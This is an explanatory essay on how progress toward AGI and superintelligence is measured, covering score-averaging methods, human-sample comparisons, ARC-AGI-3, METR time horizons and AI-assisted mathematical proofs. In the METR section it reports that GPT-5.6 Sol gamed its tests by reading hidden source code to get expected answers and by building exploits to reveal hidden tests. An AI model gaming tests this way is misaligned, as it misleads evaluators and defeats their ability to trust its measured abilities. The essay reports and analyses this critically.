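Here $s_i$ is the score for one ability in per cent, $n$ is the number of abilities, and the exponent $p$ determines how much high scores can offset low ones. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary mean. Lower exponents give low scores more influence. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With $p = -1$ the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

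GPT-5's published scores in per cent are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They add up to 570, so the arithmetic mean is 57. For $p = 0.5$, the square roots of the scores add up to about 70.05 and average 7.005, and squaring that average gives a mean of about 49. The geometric mean is zero because one score is zero, and the harmonic mean, taken as a limit, is also zero.

Fourati then averages $M_p$ over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives about 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He replaces exact zeros with $10^{-6}$ and uses a GPT-5 profile with a mean of 58% instead of 57%. With these two changes, his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% instead of zero.

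He also simulates a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. The table shows the published profile with the same change, as well as a case where the memory score is only 1%.

| Way of combining the scores | Memory storage 0% | Memory storage 1% | Memory storage 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Power mean ($p = 0.5$) | 49 | 50 | 57 |
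| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0 | 39 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0 | 9 | 49 |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when a system goes from severe amnesia to a modest memory, which supports Fourati's criticism. But the geometric mean rises by 39 points when the memory score goes from 0% to 1%, and by only 15 more when it goes from 1% to 30%. A model with a 1% score would still forget nearly everything. Graders award points on a coarse scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the memory scores of current models as "near 0%". The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on the difference between 0% and 1%, which the test can hardly measure.

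Fourati's averaged score has a milder form of this problem. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would get less than 40%, although its arithmetic mean is 90%. That score may be right for a job that needs all ten abilities, but it would be a poor guide to how well the system could do a job that needs only reading and mathematics.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. GPT-5 also got full marks in the mathematics part of the ten-ability test, a score much closer to the higher figure.

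The choice of weights affects GPT-5's score less than the choice of mean. Its arithmetic mean would be 60% if speed were left out, and about 52% if memory storage counted twice. Under all these rules, GPT-5 scores well below the well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, so the dispute is about the size of the gap.

### Should a gap count if tools can fill it?

A model without tools forgets each conversation, but a harness can save notes to a file and show them to the model the next day. With such a harness, even GPT-5 could probably recall an address it was given that morning. Its memory score would no longer be zero, and its score on Fourati's measure would rise sharply even though the model itself had not changed.

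Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think these create an illusion of general ability. Web search is another example. A model that looks facts up makes fewer mistakes, but it still cannot reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no growing memory of its own experience.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. Writing, mathematics and libraries account for much of what humans can do, and he thinks intelligence belongs to the person or model together with their tools.

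In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside and it may be impossible to separate the model from the rest. They admit that, oddly, the same model then counts as more intelligent when someone gives it a better harness. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search, not its memory. They require at least that the people in the comparison group have the same tools as the AI.

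Krakauer's comparison works better for facts than for skills. A person with severe amnesia could look up an address in a notebook, but could not become a good violinist by reading notes about yesterday's practice. Similarly, saved notes help a model only if it can understand and apply them immediately. Publishing separate scores for the model alone and for the model with its harness would therefore be useful, because the difference between them shows how much the tools contribute.

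### DeepMind's comparison with a human sample

Burnell and colleagues also object that existing tests of progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. In the ten-ability framework, for example, 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the test. Many university graduates might score less, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's intelligence.

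The DeepMind paper, published in March 2026, has its own list of ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- Perception.
- Generation, which means producing speech, text or actions.
- Attention.
- Learning.
- Memory.
- Reasoning.
- Metacognition, which means knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking.
- Executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The list omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware and networks, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it everywhere.

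Their protocol has three steps. Testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and answer format, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

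The result is a profile showing where the system falls within the range of human scores on each of ten faculties, so a high score on one doesn't obscure a low score on another. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median in one or more faculties to struggle with at least some real situations, while a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. Like the Levels of AGI grid, this sets a harder standard than matching one median person. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

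The paper profiles three hypothetical systems but no real ones, and nobody appears to have published a complete profile of a real system since. One obstacle is a lack of suitable tests. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where suitable tests are scarcest. Google planned to announce the winners on 1 June 2026. Entrants could try their tests on frontier models, but a full profile would also need the large human sample.

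### One factor behind many benchmarks

Another line of research looks for general intelligence in the relationships between test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that a single factor, *g*, explained this. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences in people's scores.

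Krakauer applied the same idea to AI by treating language models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis covers the 19 models that have scores on the same five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science.

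He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores, called the first component, that best captures the differences between models. He first rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a variance of 1, so the five benchmarks had a total variance of 5. The first component accounted for 4.50 of that, or 90%. Models that did well on one benchmark nearly always did well on the others.

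Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at almost everything, so even unrelated skills would appear to rise together. Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component still accounted for 77%, far more than randomly shuffled scores would produce.

The "fall" in his title comes from comparing different periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialise, for example in programming or in long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but each of these periods contains only seven models. Scores near a benchmark's maximum may also have contributed to the fall, since they leave few real differences for a common factor to explain. For models released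 after September 2024, he had only four complete sets of scores, on a smaller group of benchmarks. The first component's share was 64%, and he could not confirm a second factor statistically.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor hides trade-offs. When he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. But most of this follows from the arithmetic. The first component was close to a plain average of the five scores, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high value on one benchmark forces lower values elsewhere. Five equally variable benchmarks would have an average correlation of −0.25 for this reason alone. Competition mathematics and PhD-level science still correlated positively, as did school arithmetic and programming. These results are more informative, and they suggest that models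 have some specialities within their general ability.

Larger studies also find a common factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models in 2024, according to Krakauer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that their general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac thought the results reflected achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, more than intelligence.

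Models can share a very strong common factor and still be much weaker at some abilities than others, because the factor depends on differences between models. A test on which every model scores zero cannot affect the result. Long-term memory storage would drop out of the analysis for this reason if other models scored zero on it, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 do. A common factor therefore shows that models tend to improve on many benchmarks together, but not that they are good at everything a person can do.

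### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmark scores rise together, a single number can summarise them fairly well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one of the best-known summaries, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks by estimating both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is a rise of about 41 points in three and a half years, or roughly 12 a year.

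The index is useful for tracking whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, since it still works after models reach the maximum score on one benchmark. But 167 is not a percentage, and no value on the scale represents an educated adult or superintelligence. Epoch could give the same benchmarks to people, but the result would depend on which benchmarks it chose. A typical adult would get most PhD-level science questions wrong but could easily remember a conversation from the day before. That person would rank far below current models on a set of mostly academic questions, but much higher if the set included more memory tasks.

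### Are human tests valid for machines?

Short mental tests are useful for people because their scores predict much more than test performance. As Krakauer notes, human *g* strongly predicts educational success, job performance and health. Researchers have not established the same for AI. Burnell and colleagues say empirical work is still needed to find out how a weakness in one faculty affects a system's real-world performance.

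*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory do not carry over to language models at all. It attributes the general factor in humans to shared brain resources, genes and efficiency, and the one in models to correlations in the training data, the design of the network and sensitivity to the wording of questions. The causes may well differ, but the scores can still be useful, because a test can show that a model forgets an address whatever the reason.

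One of the paper's arguments is unsound. Eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test, and the paper calculates that the probability of this happening by chance is about $10^{-120}$. The calculation assumes that the models were guessing between two answers. Such a low probability is good evidence that they were not guessing, and the obvious explanation for their scores is that the questions were too easy for them.

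Experiments give a clearer idea of what goes wrong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three human tests and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of the tests measures spatial memory by hiding tokens in boxes. The player opens one box at a time and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain a token. A perfect score is 1.

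Eleven people averaged 0.900 from memory and 0.981 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score in one setting rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a written description of the picture that contained no new information, so its difficulty was using what was in the picture rather than remembering.

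People averaged 81% on pattern puzzles made of pictures, but only about 43% on a version made of letters and symbols, which nine people tried. Models, by contrast, did better with text than with pictures. Some results also varied greatly between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three runs, so a single run could have made it look either good or very bad at the test.

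In the third test, players sort cards by a hidden rule and have to notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same kind of task to test adaptation, and gave GPT-5 a score of zero. Yet Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did better on card sorting than on their two other tests, and that several reached the human range. The two teams may have presented the cards differently or set different pass marks. The human comparison groups were also very small. But the contrast shows that a model's profile can depend heavily on the exact version of each test, even when the ability has the same name.

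## How well do current systems handle new problems, long tasks and real work?

Most tests of mental ability take only minutes and come with instructions. Jobs and research projects can last for months, and people often have to work out what the goal is. Researchers have therefore tried AI systems on games with unstated rules, programming tasks that take people hours or days, unsolved mathematics and office work. The systems of 2026 did extremely well on some of these, especially where a computer could check the answer.

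### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees abstract shapes on a screen and can take a few actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes one game as a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player extends, retracts and rotates coloured mechanisms. Players have to find out by experiment what each action does, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games require only very basic knowledge, such as an understanding of objects and simple geometry, so a good education gives little advantage.

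ARC Prize first had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI system's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so a program that finds the solution after thousands of random moves gets little credit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, presents this score as a measure of how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

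Humans can solve all of ARC Prize's games, but AI systems could at first solve almost none. In the April revision of its paper, ARC Prize reported that the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Its page *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every developer's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores at different reasoning-effort settings.

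| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none" than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out, rather than working it out. That fits the very low memory scores of earlier models on the ten-ability test. However, the adapter only preserves work within a game, so it does not give Astra a lasting memory.

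TNW's title goes too far. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW, Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness, and tripling that gives less than 25%. Most of Astra's lead over Sol must therefore come from the model. But TNW is right that news reports should not have compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

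ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra's score with the adapter better indicates what the product can do, since customers normally use a model with its developer's software.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI. The result weakens the argument that language models always need far more practice than people, because Astra learned each game from less experience of it than a typical player. But the comparison doesn't count Astra's training. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became less reliable once models were trained on data aimed at them, and developers can make many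 similar games for a model to practise on.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games test a small part of that. The games have a fixed format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite solution. Most everyday tasks are less predictable and less clearly defined. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's result.

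### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something the games leave out, which is how a model copes as tasks get longer. It first records how long skilled people take to complete a large number of tasks, most of them in software. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human completion time. The curve has this form:

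$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of $t$ at which its chance of success is one half), and $b$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon therefore refers to human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it is not how long the AI can run without stopping, and that a model may finish a task that takes a person ten hours in much less time.

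| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first two values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the others appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even after a correction of that size, the horizon grew more than a hundredfold in three years.

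A 50% success rate is too low for most work, and horizons at higher rates are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two values imply that $b$ is about 0.8. On the fitted curve, GPT-5 would then have a 90% horizon of roughly nine minutes and about a 36% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. So a model can fail tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. The choice of tasks also matters a lot. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by more than half when METR moved from its older set of tasks to the one used in the table.

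By mid-2026 the models had outgrown these tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same harness. On one task, it found hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

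- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- 71 hours if METR leaves out the attempts in which the model cheated, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The second interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considers none of the three values robust. Its usual method gives the first value, which was close to the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Other evidence led METR to think that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

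The results varied so much because there were too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks on which it fails. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a full day. If a model can do most of the day-long tasks, only a few informative ones remain, and the estimate can change enormously depending on how a few attempts are treated. METR therefore regards any value above 16 hours on this set as unreliable. The "at least" in Claude Mythos Preview's result is important because the tasks could not show how much higher its horizon was.

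METR published newer measurements, which include much longer tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and METR had to estimate how long the longest tasks would take people, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

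In the same update, METR also tested models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The test-design result would be more informative if we knew how often human researchers new to the job succeed, since designing a good test is hard for people too. The philosophy result does include a human comparison, and language models have been trained on nearly everything written in that field.

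Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. From OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI, he concludes that the real research tasks AI can finish are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could finish with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend had predicted.

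Real work is a better guide to usefulness than a benchmark, so Naam's evidence is a serious challenge to the benchmark. But four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and employees probably give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail. His evidence that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work now is stronger than his evidence on whether it will keep growing.

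### Unsolved mathematics

Mathematics is useful for testing AI because a problem can be extremely hard and still have an answer a computer can check. The hardest tier of the benchmark FrontierMath consists of research-level problems with known answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced this tier in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch later corrected errors in the benchmark and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. It then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

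Open problems are a harder test than benchmark problems because nobody knows the solutions yet, so a developer cannot have trained a model on them. Since September, AI companies have announced several major results on open problems, some much better verified than others.

OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem remains disputed. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed according to the Navier–Stokes equations. Scientific American explains that OpenAI's proof solves the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it, but relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. Many experts had imagined the problem without such a force, so some may regard the solution as a loophole.

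The originality of the work is also in doubt. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI followed the route that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been taking, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He credits two other mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, with the key ideas. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* says the BBC reported in December that researchers had less confidence in this proof than in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

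On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper claiming to prove the result without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported shortly afterwards that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released. The proof cannot be confirmed until others can examine the certificate.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics, mentions that some papers were retracted because of mistakes, although this is weak evidence. The total of 722 is therefore a poor guide to how many theorems mathematicians will eventually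 accept.

One of OpenAI's October claims was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a series of well-understood exceptions. If this is true, a known formula always gives a close estimate of the number of primes below a given value. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis being true.

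Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude and published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of theorems, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

A computer check of a proof can go wrong mainly because the checking program has a fault or because the file proves a slightly different statement from the intended one. To guard against a faulty program, the Lean community ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched the one already in Mathlib. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude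 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which means they rely on no other unproved assumptions.

The verified result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, though not the broadest version proposed. Either result implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so the proof of that statement no longer depends on OpenAI's manuscript.

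People still don't fully understand the proof. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed the checks too. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is preparing an explanation for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages and incomplete. According to the same article, Alpöge said the widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for the written proof had been a joke.

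The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in December that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, because its rules date from before AI (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The delay is not due to a known error in the proof.

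It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. Alpöge chose the approach. He had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the project towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then did much of the hardest technical work, including crucial steps in areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered, and he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. The result doesn't show that Claude would have chosen the same direction by itself.

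An earlier attempt supports that caution. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, although it produced a new partial result. Anthropic did not expect those methods to lead to a proof. Three months later, a different method produced one. That is very fast progress, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of it came from a better model and how much from Alpöge's idea.

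### Office and software work

The same models have less impressive results on ordinary work. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations.

Scores like these are easy to misread because some tests give partial credit. A system that gets nine of the ten steps right in every task would score 90% with partial credit, but zero if only completed tasks counted. Unless the test gives credit only for finished tasks, Astra's 72.6% is not evidence that it can finish nearly three quarters of them without help. The same caution applies to Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude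 Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on that test's partial-credit measure.

AA-AnalystAgent is a stricter test, with questions that require a model to find and combine the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its average accuracy on a single attempt is between 62.5% and about 91%. It would be 62.5% if the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, and about 91% if it were equally likely to make a mistake on any question. The second case would be more of a problem for an employer, who would have to check every answer.

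OpenAI also has a test of everyday tasks, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes or finding a kindergarten after moving house. About 100 users wrote the tasks and grading criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. This is a large improvement in nine months on tasks that most adults can do. But OpenAI designed the test and scored its own models, and AI companies use tests of this kind to improve their models, so results from an independent version would be much stronger evidence.

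Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied what software developers produce with AI, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) summarises their findings. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase correspondingly. At the 180% figure, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

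One explanation is that AI writes a lot of code that is not very useful. Another is that writing code was never the main obstacle. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, fix what breaks and persuade people to use the product, and a team can release software only as fast as its slowest step allows. In that case, even excellent AI programmers would have a modest effect until AI could also do the other steps or companies changed how they worked. The study measures the combined output of people and AI, so it cannot settle how capable the models are. But it shows that a rise in coding activity is a poor measure of how much more software people get.

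### Peaks of a jagged profile, or more than modest?

One interpretation of these results is that AI's abilities are uneven, astonishing on some tasks but still modest overall. The other is that AI now does so well on so many tasks that "modest" is the wrong word.

The first interpretation has a plausible mechanism. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts, which is easy when a computer can run a program or check a proof. It is much harder to score a choice of research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. The known weaknesses are the ones this explanation would predict. Models fell short when METR asked them to design tests or assess arguments, and Naam's data on work inside AI companies are also consistent with the explanation.

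Current systems' strengths cover a wide range, however. Maze games, software and number theory have little in common except that success is easy to recognise. Within this range, performance has also become fairly even. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index by subject and gives Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. If points on the two scales are comparable, Astra's six-point gap equals about half a year of progress at the index's average rate since GPT-4.

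People who prefer the first interpretation could reply that companies announce their successes and keep quiet about their failures, and that some of the thousands of open problems are bound to suit AI. This is a good objection to the long lists of solved problems, but a weak one to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had singled out long before AI could attempt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point in a comment that Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky adds that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. He thinks the same methods could make AI very good at anything that people can test definitively, including improving AI.

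His argument depends on how much valuable work is testable in this sense. Parts of AI research are testable, and METR reported in November that AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Much of management, law, politics and everyday life is not testable. Developers can make some vague tasks testable by writing detailed criteria, as OpenAI did for meal planning, but a model may then learn to satisfy the criteria without doing the job well. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows what can happen when a model learns to pursue a score.

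Judging by the evidence from 2026, AI's ability to solve well-defined problems is no longer modest, even by expert standards. "Modest" still reasonably describes the judgement that models show when nobody has defined the problem for them, though the tests of that judgement, such as METR's November tasks, are few and new. If models improve on those tasks as quickly as they did on programming, the first interpretation will become very hard to defend. If they improve slowly while continuing to produce new mathematical results, the jagged profile will look more like a lasting result of how developers train these systems than a temporary stage.

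## How far are today's systems from superintelligence?

No frontier model of December 2026 meets any of the well-known definitions of superintelligence. It is harder to say how far they fall short, because the definitions differ on whom a system must outperform. Researchers also disagree about how much effort it would take to get from a machine with ordinary human ability to one that far surpasses the best human minds.

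### What a system would have to beat

Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses almost the same definition but replaces "greatly" with "substantially". Neither definition specifies how large the margin must be. In an expert survey from the early 2010s, reposted online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Bostrom and Vincent Müller used a looser standard, asking about machines that greatly surpass every human "in most professions". A system that greatly surpassed every human in 60% of professions and was useless in the rest would meet the survey's standard but fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

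On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares distinguish "superhuman" AI from "superintelligent" AI. A superhuman AI is clearly, though perhaps only slightly, better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. Top humans may still do better at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI is so far ahead that no individual or real group of people can compete with it in any domain of practical importance.

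Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete standard. By their standard, a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology and knowledge of 2010, because otherwise people could in theory match any system by first building a superintelligence and then using it.

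They also consider a "human obsolescence" test, in which a system counts as superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They decide against it because it could be much harder to pass. People working with a powerful AI might still add something long after the AI had overtaken every unaided group.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay by Steve Newman from the GPT-4 period, describes an earlier stage in which AI modestly exceeds human ability at almost all economically meaningful tasks, including open-ended ones such as designing better AI. The table orders the standards roughly from least to most demanding.

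| Standard | Whom the AI must beat | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI (Yudkowsky and Soares) | the most competent individuals | a wide range of difficult tasks | possibly slight |
| Intermediate superintelligence (Newman) | people in general | almost all economically meaningful tasks | modest |
| The expert survey | every individual | most professions | great |
| Bostrom's definition | humans, without further detail | virtually all domains of interest | great |
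| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | virtually all tasks | a reliable win in a tenth of the time |
| Superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Soares) | individuals and real groups | every practically important domain | people cannot compete |
| Human obsolescence | the same AI with human helpers | general intelligence as a whole | helpers add almost nothing |

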